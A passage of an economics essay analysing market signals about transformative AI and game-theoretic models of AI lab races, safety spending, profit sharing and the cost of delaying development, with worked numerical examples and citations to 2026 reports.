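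Anthropic's share price probably doesn't track the chance of full automation closely, because it rose by nearly two thirds in little more than a week and it is hard to think of any news that would justify such a large change in that chance. 快科技 attributes part of the swing to the small number of shares available to trade. Anthropic eventually sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), or about 6 percent of the larger share count. With so few shares to trade, a small group of enthusiastic or nervous buyers can set the price for the whole company.

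OpenAI's valuation is less volatile mainly because investors negotiate it only occasionally. It was $852 billion in March 2026. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company later hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but scaled back its plans after investors sold off AI shares. A reverse valuation is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

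### Why investment is so far below the optimum in models

Investment is another sign of what people expect, since companies that anticipated an enormous gain would presumably spend heavily to reach it. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, much of it in data centers and chips for AI. Including other companies and countries, a reasonable guess for worldwide investment is $1 trillion. That is less than 1 percent of world output, and 4 percent of the $25 trillion recommended for 2025 in the GATE model.

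Individual developers have made large commitments too. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, report that the $81.3 billion from the public offering would cover about one year of Anthropic's computing costs, and that huge contracts it cannot cancel come due in later years. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives a total of $518 billion for the company's ambitions, more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Even if Anthropic spent that total in one year, the spending would be only 2 percent of GATE's figure.

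One explanation is that companies keep too little of the gain. In the running example, bringing full automation forward by a year adds about $57 trillion of present value. A planner who cared about everyone would spend $1 trillion to bring it forward by a single week. Developers who kept 2 percent of the gain would get only $1.1 trillion from a year, so they would spend $1 trillion only if it brought automation forward by more than ten months. Potlogea and Ho found that letting companies keep only a small share of the gain barely changed GATE's optimum, but they applied this assumption only to research. A small share should also discourage spending on chips and data centers.

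Uncertainty further lowers the incentive to invest. With uncertainty added to GATE, optimal investment was still around 15 percent of world output, but investors may have much greater doubts than Potlogea and Ho assumed. If full automation has a 10 percent chance of happening, bringing it forward by a year is worth $5.7 trillion to the planner and $114 billion to developers who keep 2 percent. For developers to break even on $1 trillion of spending, it would have to bring full automation forward by nearly nine years.

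By this calculation, developers are investing too much. The spending makes sense only if it also earns money from ordinary sales, raises the chance of success or wins customers from rivals. It probably does all three to some extent, but the calculation shows that the gap between $1 trillion and $25 trillion easily disappears when investors keep only a small part of an uncertain gain.

Physical limits must explain some of the gap. Going from $1 trillion to $25 trillion a year would take between four and five doublings, and chip factories and power plants take years to build. Spending more before they were ready would mostly raise prices. However, the rent on an H100 fell by more than half between early 2023 and late 2025, which is weak evidence that a chip shortage isn't the main constraint. The evidence is weak because better chips also lower the rent on old ones. OpenAI's smaller funding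 round suggests that developers are short of willing investors as well as equipment.

GATE's optimum could also be too high, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If growth after rapid AI progress is closer to the 3.5 percent that economists predicted than to 20 percent, there is much less to gain from hurrying.

Weak capture and uncertainty seem enough to explain the low investment, though the other two explanations are probably also true. Low investment is therefore poor evidence either that the gain is small or that investors have overlooked it.

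### Why both a boom and a catastrophe should raise interest rates

Share prices are a bad guide to fears of catastrophe because a share pays nothing either if everyone dies or if the company goes bankrupt for ordinary reasons. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

The Ramsey rule implies that people have less reason to save if they expect a boom to make them much richer or expect humanity to go extinct soon. Either expectation should raise real interest rates, because borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders.

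How much they should rise depends on how likely people think these outcomes are. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and growth is 2 percent for the first ten years, then either stays there or jumps to 10 percent for the remaining twenty. With impatience at 1 percent and a curvature of 2, the discount rate is 5 percent in ordinary years and 21 percent during the boom. A dollar paid in 30 years is then worth 23 cents today if growth stays ordinary and 1.4 cents if the boom happens. The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, and its yearly yield can be calculated from that price.

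A catastrophe works the same way, except that the bond is worth nothing if everyone dies before it pays.

| Chance of the outcome | Rise in 30-year yield if it is a boom | Rise in 30-year yield if it is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 100% | 10.4 points | Nobody would buy the bond |

If investors were certain of a boom, the yield would rise dramatically, but a 10 percent chance would raise it by only a third of a percentage point. Yields often move that much within a few months for other reasons. The interest-rate test can therefore detect a widespread belief that AI will probably transform the economy, but it would easily miss the 10 percent chance in the reverse valuation. So AI shares worth $4 trillion are consistent with fairly ordinary bond yields.

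The effect is small because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. The payment is worth so little in the boom that the price comes almost entirely from the ordinary futures. A 10 percent chance of a boom can therefore lower the price by at most about 10 percent, which adds only a little to the yearly yield when spread over 30 years.

### What bond yields have done so far

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates across countries, using yields on inflation-protected bonds and ordinary bond yields adjusted by surveys of expected inflation. They found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates. For the effect of expected catastrophe on rates, they relied on earlier research, which found that people save less when they expect to die sooner or fear nuclear war. This evidence is less direct because one person's shorter life expectancy doesn't change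 market rates.

"AGI and the EMH", published in January 2023, concluded from low real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or disastrous, within 30 years. The yield on 30-year US inflation-protected bonds was about 1.5 percent then and had risen to about 2.6 percent by late 2025. Duprey's account of Anthropic's fall suggests that Treasury yields were rising again in November 2026.

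The rise of about one point matches the table's figure for a 25 percent chance of a boom. But heavy government borrowing or the Federal Reserve's decision to reduce its bond holdings could also explain it. The level isn't unusual either, since long-term inflation-protected bonds yielded around 4 percent in early 2000, during the internet boom. If investors thought explosive growth was more likely than not, yields should be well above 2.6 percent.

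The AI industry also affects interest rates by borrowing. If companies finance $1 trillion a year of data centers partly with debt, they compete with other borrowers and push rates up. This would happen even if lenders expected AI to produce only slightly better software.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by measuring American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields moved substantially, especially on long-term bonds, and on average they fell. They fell on ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

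In their model, lower yields after the releases mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or to see extinction or extreme abundance as less likely. Investors may have been reassured that a new AI model was less dangerous than they had feared, or disappointed that it was less capable than they had hoped. A release changes prices only to the extent that it differs from what investors already expected, so even a very capable model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one.

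The result is therefore evidence of how investors changed their minds, and much weaker evidence of what they believed to begin with. The sample is also small, and the windows last several weeks, so the effects of inflation reports and central bank decisions can easily be confused with those of AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that changing uncertainty about growth drove the results, but their model treats all savers as one person. In the Marginal Revolution model from an earlier section, AI lowers the safe rate because people want protection against ending up among the losers. Yields could then fall as belief in transformative AI grows, which would undermine the test altogether.

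### Who would bet against the bond market

The interest-rate test also assumes that bond prices reflect informed beliefs about AI. Many of the largest holders of long-term bonds own them for reasons that don't depend on any view about AI. Pension funds and insurers need them to match payments they will owe decades from now, and central banks buy them as a matter of policy.

Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who disagrees with the market can profit if the market is wrong. Someone who expects real rates to rise can borrow bonds, sell them now, and buy them back at a lower price if rates do rise. If the yield on the 30-year bond rose from 2.6 to 5.6 percent tomorrow, its price would fall by 58 percent. Hedge funds would surely make this trade if they expected such a rise.

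The short seller may have to wait years for the yield to rise. If the yield first fell by one percentage point, the bond's price would rise by 34 percent, and the short seller might run out of money before the yield rose. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. They matter more for a bet on AI than for most bets because a trader who expects full automation in 2040 needs other investors to change their minds well before then.

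A boom would also make the winnings less useful, since the trader would be living in a much richer world. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to make the trade, because it pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. They could instead borrow now and spend the money immediately, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at close to the government's rate. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect a boom than that they don't expect a catastrophe.

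## How the size of the gain affects racing and safety

If full automation is worth even a fraction of these estimates, companies have a strong reason to achieve it first. According to Shortform, Stuart Russell thinks the size of the prize pushes them to put speed ahead of safety. In economic models of races, a larger prize makes rivals spend more, but makes them less careful only under some conditions. The number of rivals and the gap between winning and losing often matter more than the size of the prize.

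### Four rivals and a trillion-dollar prize

Suppose that several firms compete for a prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend R expects to gain

V × x/(x + R) − x

The firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × R/(x + R)² = 1. With n equal firms, R is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Four firms competing for $1 trillion would spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion in total. Two firms would spend a total of $500 billion, and ten would spend $900 billion.

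Doubling the prize doubles the spending. The same formula applies if the firms divide the market in proportion to what they spend, so a race can be costly even without a single winner. But it is costly only if spending strongly affects the result. If a firm that spends twice as much as a rival has only 1.4 times the rival's chance of winning, instead of twice, the four firms' total spending falls by half, to $375 billion.

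In the running example, a 10 percent chance of keeping 2 percent of the gain is worth $4 trillion to developers. Four equal rivals would together spend $3 trillion to win it, about three years of worldwide AI investment at the current rate. Some of that money would make automation arrive sooner, and some would only change which developer achieves it first. But a firm can spend heavily and still be careful, so the contest alone is not enough to tell whether a larger prize leads to more accidents.

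### When safety costs time

Now suppose that firms can also go faster by taking less care. Let s be the amount of safety a firm chooses, p(s) its chance of winning, d(s) the chance of an accident if it wins, and H the firm's own loss in an accident. The firm chooses s to maximize

p(s) × [(1 − d(s))V − d(s)H]

More safety (s) lowers both the firm's chance of being first (p) and the chance of an accident (d). If H is zero, the firm's expected payoff is V × p(s) × (1 − d(s)). Doubling the prize, V, doubles the payoff from every choice of s, so the best choice stays the same. A larger prize gives the firm more to lose in an accident, but it makes being first more valuable by the same proportion.

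If the loss H is above zero, the firm's best level of safety depends on the ratio of H to the prize V. If V grows while H stays fixed, the loss matters less relative to the prize, so the firm chooses less safety.

Suppose, for example, that safety is the chance of avoiding an accident, and that four equal rivals each lose 1.25 percent of their chance of winning for every percentage point of safety they add. If H is zero, they settle at 80 percent safety. Another percentage point would raise the chance of avoiding an accident by one part in 80, or 1.25 percent, which only offsets the lower chance of winning. For other values of H, the chance of an accident is V/(V + H) − 0.8, or zero if that is negative.

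| Prize | Accident risk if H is zero | If H is $100 billion | If H is a tenth of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| $2 trillion | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| $10 trillion | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| $40 trillion | 20% | 19.8% | 11% |

The middle column supports the common claim only up to a point. Raising the prize from $400 billion to $2 trillion increases the risk from zero to 15 percent, but raising it from $10 trillion to $40 trillion hardly changes the risk. Once the prize is far larger than anything the firm could lose, the firm behaves almost as if H were zero. Developers who expect to keep 2 percent of the gain from full automation would therefore be about as reckless as those who expect to keep 30 percent.

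The number of rivals has a larger effect. If H is zero and adding safety reduces a firm's odds against each rival by as much as before, two firms choose complete safety, three accept a 10 percent risk, four accept 20 percent and ten accept 33 percent.

### When safety costs money

Some safety measures, such as hiring more security staff, need not slow a firm down. Suppose that the risk of an accident is 20 percent without these measures, and that each $7 billion a firm spends on them halves the risk. The firm has a one-in-four chance of winning whatever it spends on safety, and H is $100 billion. For a prize of $1 trillion, the firm would spend about $17 billion and reduce the risk to 3.7 percent. For $10 trillion, it would spend about $40 billion and reduce the risk to 0.4 percent. In this case a larger prize makes the firm safer, because the firm has more to lose from an accident and can't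 improve its chance of winning by spending less on safety.

Most safety work at AI companies probably takes both time and money. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that safety research uses the same chips as research on stronger models. A company that can buy more chips can do more of both, but when chips are scarce, each hour of safety testing delays other work.

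In both versions of its decision, the firm ignores harm to outsiders. Suppose an accident would cost everyone else $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. At a 3.7 percent risk, the expected harm is $3.7 trillion, nearly four times the prize. If the firm had to count this harm as its own, it would spend about $63 billion on safety instead of $17 billion, and the risk would fall to 0.04 percent. A larger prize can therefore make a firm safer but still leave it far less careful than everyone else would want.

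### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leaves out the size of the prize. In the model, n teams have different levels of skill, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

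A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. An enmity of 0 means a team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster a team would accept to beat a rival that would otherwise succeed safely. With an enmity of 0.3, a team would rather take a 29 percent chance of disaster to win than let the rival succeed safely.

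Because the payoff for success is always 1, making the prize ten times as large changes nothing unless it also changes the enmity. Enmity would rise if the extra money went only to the winner, and fall if most of it were shared among everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues compare cases where teams know nobody's skill, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas when skill varies between teams by as much as safety can.

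| Chance of disaster | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five or doubling the enmity raises the risk in all three cases. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than haste and teams know only their own skill, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If skill varies twice as much, the risk for five hostile teams that know everyone's skill falls from 83 to 67 percent.

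The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't react to a close rival. When everyone's skill is known, the best team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second-best, so the danger is greatest when those two are almost equally skilled.

These percentages are illustrative, and the model leaves out much that matters for companies. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond if a rival speeds up or slows down. In a disaster, a team loses at most its share of the prize, so this is a version of the safety-speed model with H set to zero.

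### The prize compared with what the losers keep

Gan's model, published in November 2026, includes a prize but reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the prize. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

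If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. An earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning. With three labs, doubling both B and Π leaves the race unchanged, but raising Π relative to B makes it faster:

| Prize, compared with the business each lab keeps | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The same size | 8% | 49% |
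| Three times as large | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 95% | 81% |

The last row is the fastest race possible because Gan holds safety research at 5 percent of computing power, so a larger prize would not speed it up. More labs again make the race much faster. When the prize is three times as large as the business, two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability, three spend 50 percent, and four or five spend 95 percent.

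Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab. The rule that would be best for the three labs lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Together, the labs are better off if they all slow down, because one of them wins the prize at any pace. When each lab decides alone, it counts only a third of the risk it adds, and it also tries to take the prize from the others.

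The numbers depend on assumptions that Gan doesn't claim to have measured. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then works out how valuable a head start must be to explain that choice. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest for the prize explains less of the difference. The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way. Better AI systems would presumably bring in more, so the labs might want to go much faster than the common rule allows.

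### When rivals slow down without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

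The size of profits doesn't affect this choice either, because multiplying profits by ten makes racing and going slowly equally more attractive. But their growth rate does. Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race and by 10 percent if they go only as fast as safety allows. If the firms start level with each other and only as far along as safety allows, they earn more together by going slowly when racing would bring a constant disaster risk of more than 10 percent a year. One firm might still earn more by racing while the other goes slowly, so a somewhat higher risk may be necessary to rule out a race.

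Armstrong and colleagues find that information about a rival makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. The findings differ because Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which both sides commit fully and only once, while Fudenberg and Koh let each side slow down on the condition that the other does.

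Fudenberg and Koh describe two earlier models that address parts of this question. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how much rivals of unequal ability invest in safety when they don't fully know each other's abilities. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race in which a competitor learns more about a risky technology by waiting to use it. A competitor with a large lead loses less by waiting, which is another reason to worry about close races.

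Experiments suggest that people who fall behind in a race also take more risks with safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a simplified AI race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Being behind led to unsafe choices more than participants' own taste for risk did. The result is only suggestive for companies, whose decisions involve boards, lawyers and far more money.

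### Whether the winner takes all

In these models, a race is most dangerous when a small lead decides the outcome. In Gan's main case, three equal labs each have a 33 percent chance of winning the prize if they arrive together. Arriving a month before the other two raises a lab's chance to only 35 percent, while arriving a year before them raises it to 55 percent. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

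Actual leads seem to be short. CA23 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it would most want to use one for safety research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that customers can also reduce their use of Anthropic's models fairly quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in three months, so a company can evidently earn a great deal without being clearly in first place.

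Cheap open-weight models reduce what the winner can charge, but their effect on safety is mixed. In the safety-speed model, a smaller prize makes firms more careful if H stays the same. But if cheap models also shrink every lab's ordinary business, the prize may be just as large relative to what the losers keep. Cheap models also let more competitors join the race.

Gan finds that complete openness would remove the incentive to race. If every lab published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Releasing a finished model months later doesn't have this effect, because the developer keeps its lead in the meantime.

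The strongest reason to expect a single winner is that AI is starting to do AI research. If labs could make a year's progress, at today's pace, in a month, a lab one month ahead could pull far ahead of its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats this kind of self-improvement as the core of its business plan in its prospectus and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. Today's AI market looks nothing like winner-take-all, but companies may be racing to win a future market that is.

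### What companies say about slowing down

Executives increasingly say they cannot stop the race alone. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and proposes three steps. Anthropic would take the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. The second, limits on the speed of progress, would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third would need agreement between governments.

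Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a company statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is". Mowshowitz likewise interprets the prospectus as meaning that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that safety measures may slow the company relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

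Gan's results mostly support the argument that a lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is large, but it is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Russell offers a reason why no company tries. He says in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. The reason about competitors holds for a prize of any size, but the one about investors fits some companies better than others. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial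 interest in the company can elect a majority of its board, so ordinary shareholders cannot simply replace the chief executive.

Anthropic's debts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Mills reports that some of the company's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand for its products. A company with such contracts needs its revenue to keep growing even if it no longer cares about making the largest possible gain.

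These statements also serve the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A limit that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, so support from a company that trails is more telling. Such support has come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

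Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in that practice. In the safety-speed model, safety that attracts staff or customers raises p(s) instead of lowering it, so safety no longer conflicts with winning. This seems plausible for visible practices such as publishing test results, but less plausible for a year's delay.

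### Governments in the race

A government has reasons to race that have little to do with the wage bill. It may fear that a rival with better AI could defeat or coerce it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity between states can therefore be high even if full automation has no economic value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

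A government with an enmity of only 0.1 would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster to win, and it would accept a higher risk if it distrusted its rival's safety work. Suppose that a government's enmity is 0.3 and that it sees a 20 percent chance of its rival's AI causing a disaster. Letting the rival win is then worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so the government would accept up to a 44 percent risk to win instead. If both governments reason this way, each can justify racing at a risk it would not take without a rival.

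*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as equal rivals that share the risk of a catastrophe. It also describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when one side has invested more in safety than the other. The side that believes its AI is safer has an extra reason to go first. Amodei's position partly follows this logic. He favors slowing down but rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

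Governments have one reason for caution that companies lack, which is that an accident would harm their own citizens. A larger H should make them more careful if they believe the danger is real. But they also depend on the AI boom. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to AI, and that American officials fear a slowdown would give China the lead.

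### Liability, profit sharing and agreed limits

Making companies pay for the harm they cause raises H. In the safety-speed example, an H equal to a quarter of the prize was enough to eliminate the risk. That is $250 billion for a $1 trillion prize, which a large company could pay, but $10 trillion for a $40 trillion prize, which is several times what any AI developer is worth. Insurance would not cover the difference. Anthropic says in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because the worst accidents might also leave nobody to sue, liability is better suited to moderate ones.

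Profit sharing can make a race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues with a promise to share extraordinarily large profits. Suppose that two teams care only about money, don't know each other's skill and agree to divide half of the prize equally. The winner gets 75 percent of the prize and the loser 25 percent, which lowers enmity from 1 to two thirds and the chance of disaster from 50 to 25 percent. With five teams, the same agreement lowers the risk only from 80 to 76 percent. They would have to share 90 percent of the prize to lower it to 44 percent.

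The effect of sharing the prize depends on who receives the money. If the winner gives half to the public and nothing to its rivals, winning is worth less but losing is no more attractive, so in the safety-speed model the sharing has the same effect as a tax. A 30 percent tax on a $1 trillion prize lowers the accident risk from 11 to 7.5 percent when H is $100 billion, but the same tax on a $10 trillion prize hardly changes the risk. Sharing also reduces the incentive to invest. Four rivals that divide half of a $1 trillion prize equally would spend $375 billion on the first contest instead of $750 billion. This reduction is beneficial if the spending only decides who wins, but harmful if the spending would have brought useful technology forward.

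Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, which would reduce the number of rivals. But a lone seller of machine labor could charge nearly the full human wage, so the public would pay for the extra safety through higher prices.

Agreed limits on speed address the race most directly, since nobody gains on a rival when everyone slows down equally. But they are hard to keep, because each company would benefit from secretly breaking them. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress suggests that outside evaluators would be useful here even if they had no power to stop anything. Companies may also need the government's help, because competitors that agree to delay their products can violate antitrust law.

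The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but has no penalties and no rules about speed. Gan estimates that if all three labs raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power without a common rule on speed, they would also race faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With such a rule, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

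A court alone cannot enforce agreements between governments. Some proposals that Fudenberg and Koh cite would rely on each side's ability to sabotage the other's data centers. Amodei suggests trying to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips, and notes that the United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each government some evidence about accidents on the other side, though it would not limit how fast either develops AI. That evidence could reduce the pressure to race, because a government that overestimates its rival's carelessness has one more reason to race.

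## How much delay and safety spending the gain can justify

A common speed limit on AI development would make competing companies safer, but it would also delay the gain, and safety research uses people and chips that could do other work. Economists have tried to estimate how much delay and safety spending the gain justifies. Their answers depend mostly on how much risk the delay or spending removes, which nobody knows, and on whether they count lives as well as dollars.

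### The price of a year's delay

Postponing full automation by a year costs about $57 trillion in the running example, which is roughly one year's gain, or 3 percent of the $2,000 trillion present value.

Suppose that rushing to automate could lose the gain forever, for example by causing a disaster that leads every country to ban the machines. A year's delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of that loss by 3 percentage points. If the disaster would also destroy the existing economy, a reduction of 1 point is enough, because world output without automation has a present value of about $3,670 trillion, which brings the total at risk to $5,670 trillion.

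The table gives the risk, in percentage points, that a delay would have to eliminate to break even.

| Length of delay | Only the gain at stake, 3% discount rate | Only the gain, 5% | Only the gain, 10% | Existing output at stake too, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 13 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 25 | 53 | 8.9 |

These figures assume that the delay removes the whole risk. When the risk is high and the delay removes only part of it, a smaller reduction is enough, because even postponing a disaster is a benefit. If the chance of losing everything is 20 percent, a year's delay needs to lower it by less than half a percentage point to break even. At 35 percent, the delay breaks even without lowering the risk at all, because full automation is then worth no more than never automating.

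Waiting can also be worthwhile because people learn in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), as summarized in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), shows that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. In the running example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the machines would destroy the economy, and that a year of testing might reveal this in time to stop. Waiting a year is better than starting now if the tests have at least a 3.5 percent chance of revealing the danger. If people could simply switch the machines off after something went wrong, most of this advantage would disappear, because they would learn faster by starting.

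Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones also summarizes, offer an argument against delay. They suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend properly on reducing them. Faster growth would shorten this period. If each year of waiting carries a 0.2 percent risk of some other catastrophe that richer societies would prevent, a delay has to reduce AI risk by an additional 0.2 percentage points per year to be worthwhile. The argument is weaker when AI is itself the main source of danger and safety work needs time as well as money.

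### One company's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

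If all progress toward full automation stopped for six weeks, the cost in the running example would be about $6.6 trillion. But a delay at one company slows the world by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continued during the pause. Lifland thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the delay. If full automation were delayed by the same two to three days, the cost to the world would be around $0.4 trillion, and the pause would need to reduce the risk of losing everything by less than a hundredth of a percentage point to break even.

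The benefit also shrinks, because researchers elsewhere did not gain six weeks to solve safety problems. The pause helps mainly by making Anthropic's own next model safer and harder to steal, which could matter a great deal if that model would otherwise have caused a disaster.

Anthropic loses more than two or three days from the pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors didn't seem worried. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though they were moving that much for other reasons at the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for later stages of training,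 in which case it would lose little from the pause.

A rule that slows the use of AI in AI research would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model with both waiting periods. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because each late model makes its successors late. They are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

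In the running example, a worldwide delay of 126 days would cost about $20 trillion. When existing output is at stake, the delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about a third of a percentage point. The delay is still much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. A ten-year delay costs a quarter of the gain. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. If ten years of extra work would eliminate a 10 percent risk of losing everything, the benefit would just about cover the cost of the delay, even without counting lives. If the work would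 remove only half of that risk, the delay would cost more than it saved on the same measure.

### Why people might accept a 33 percent risk or only 2 percent

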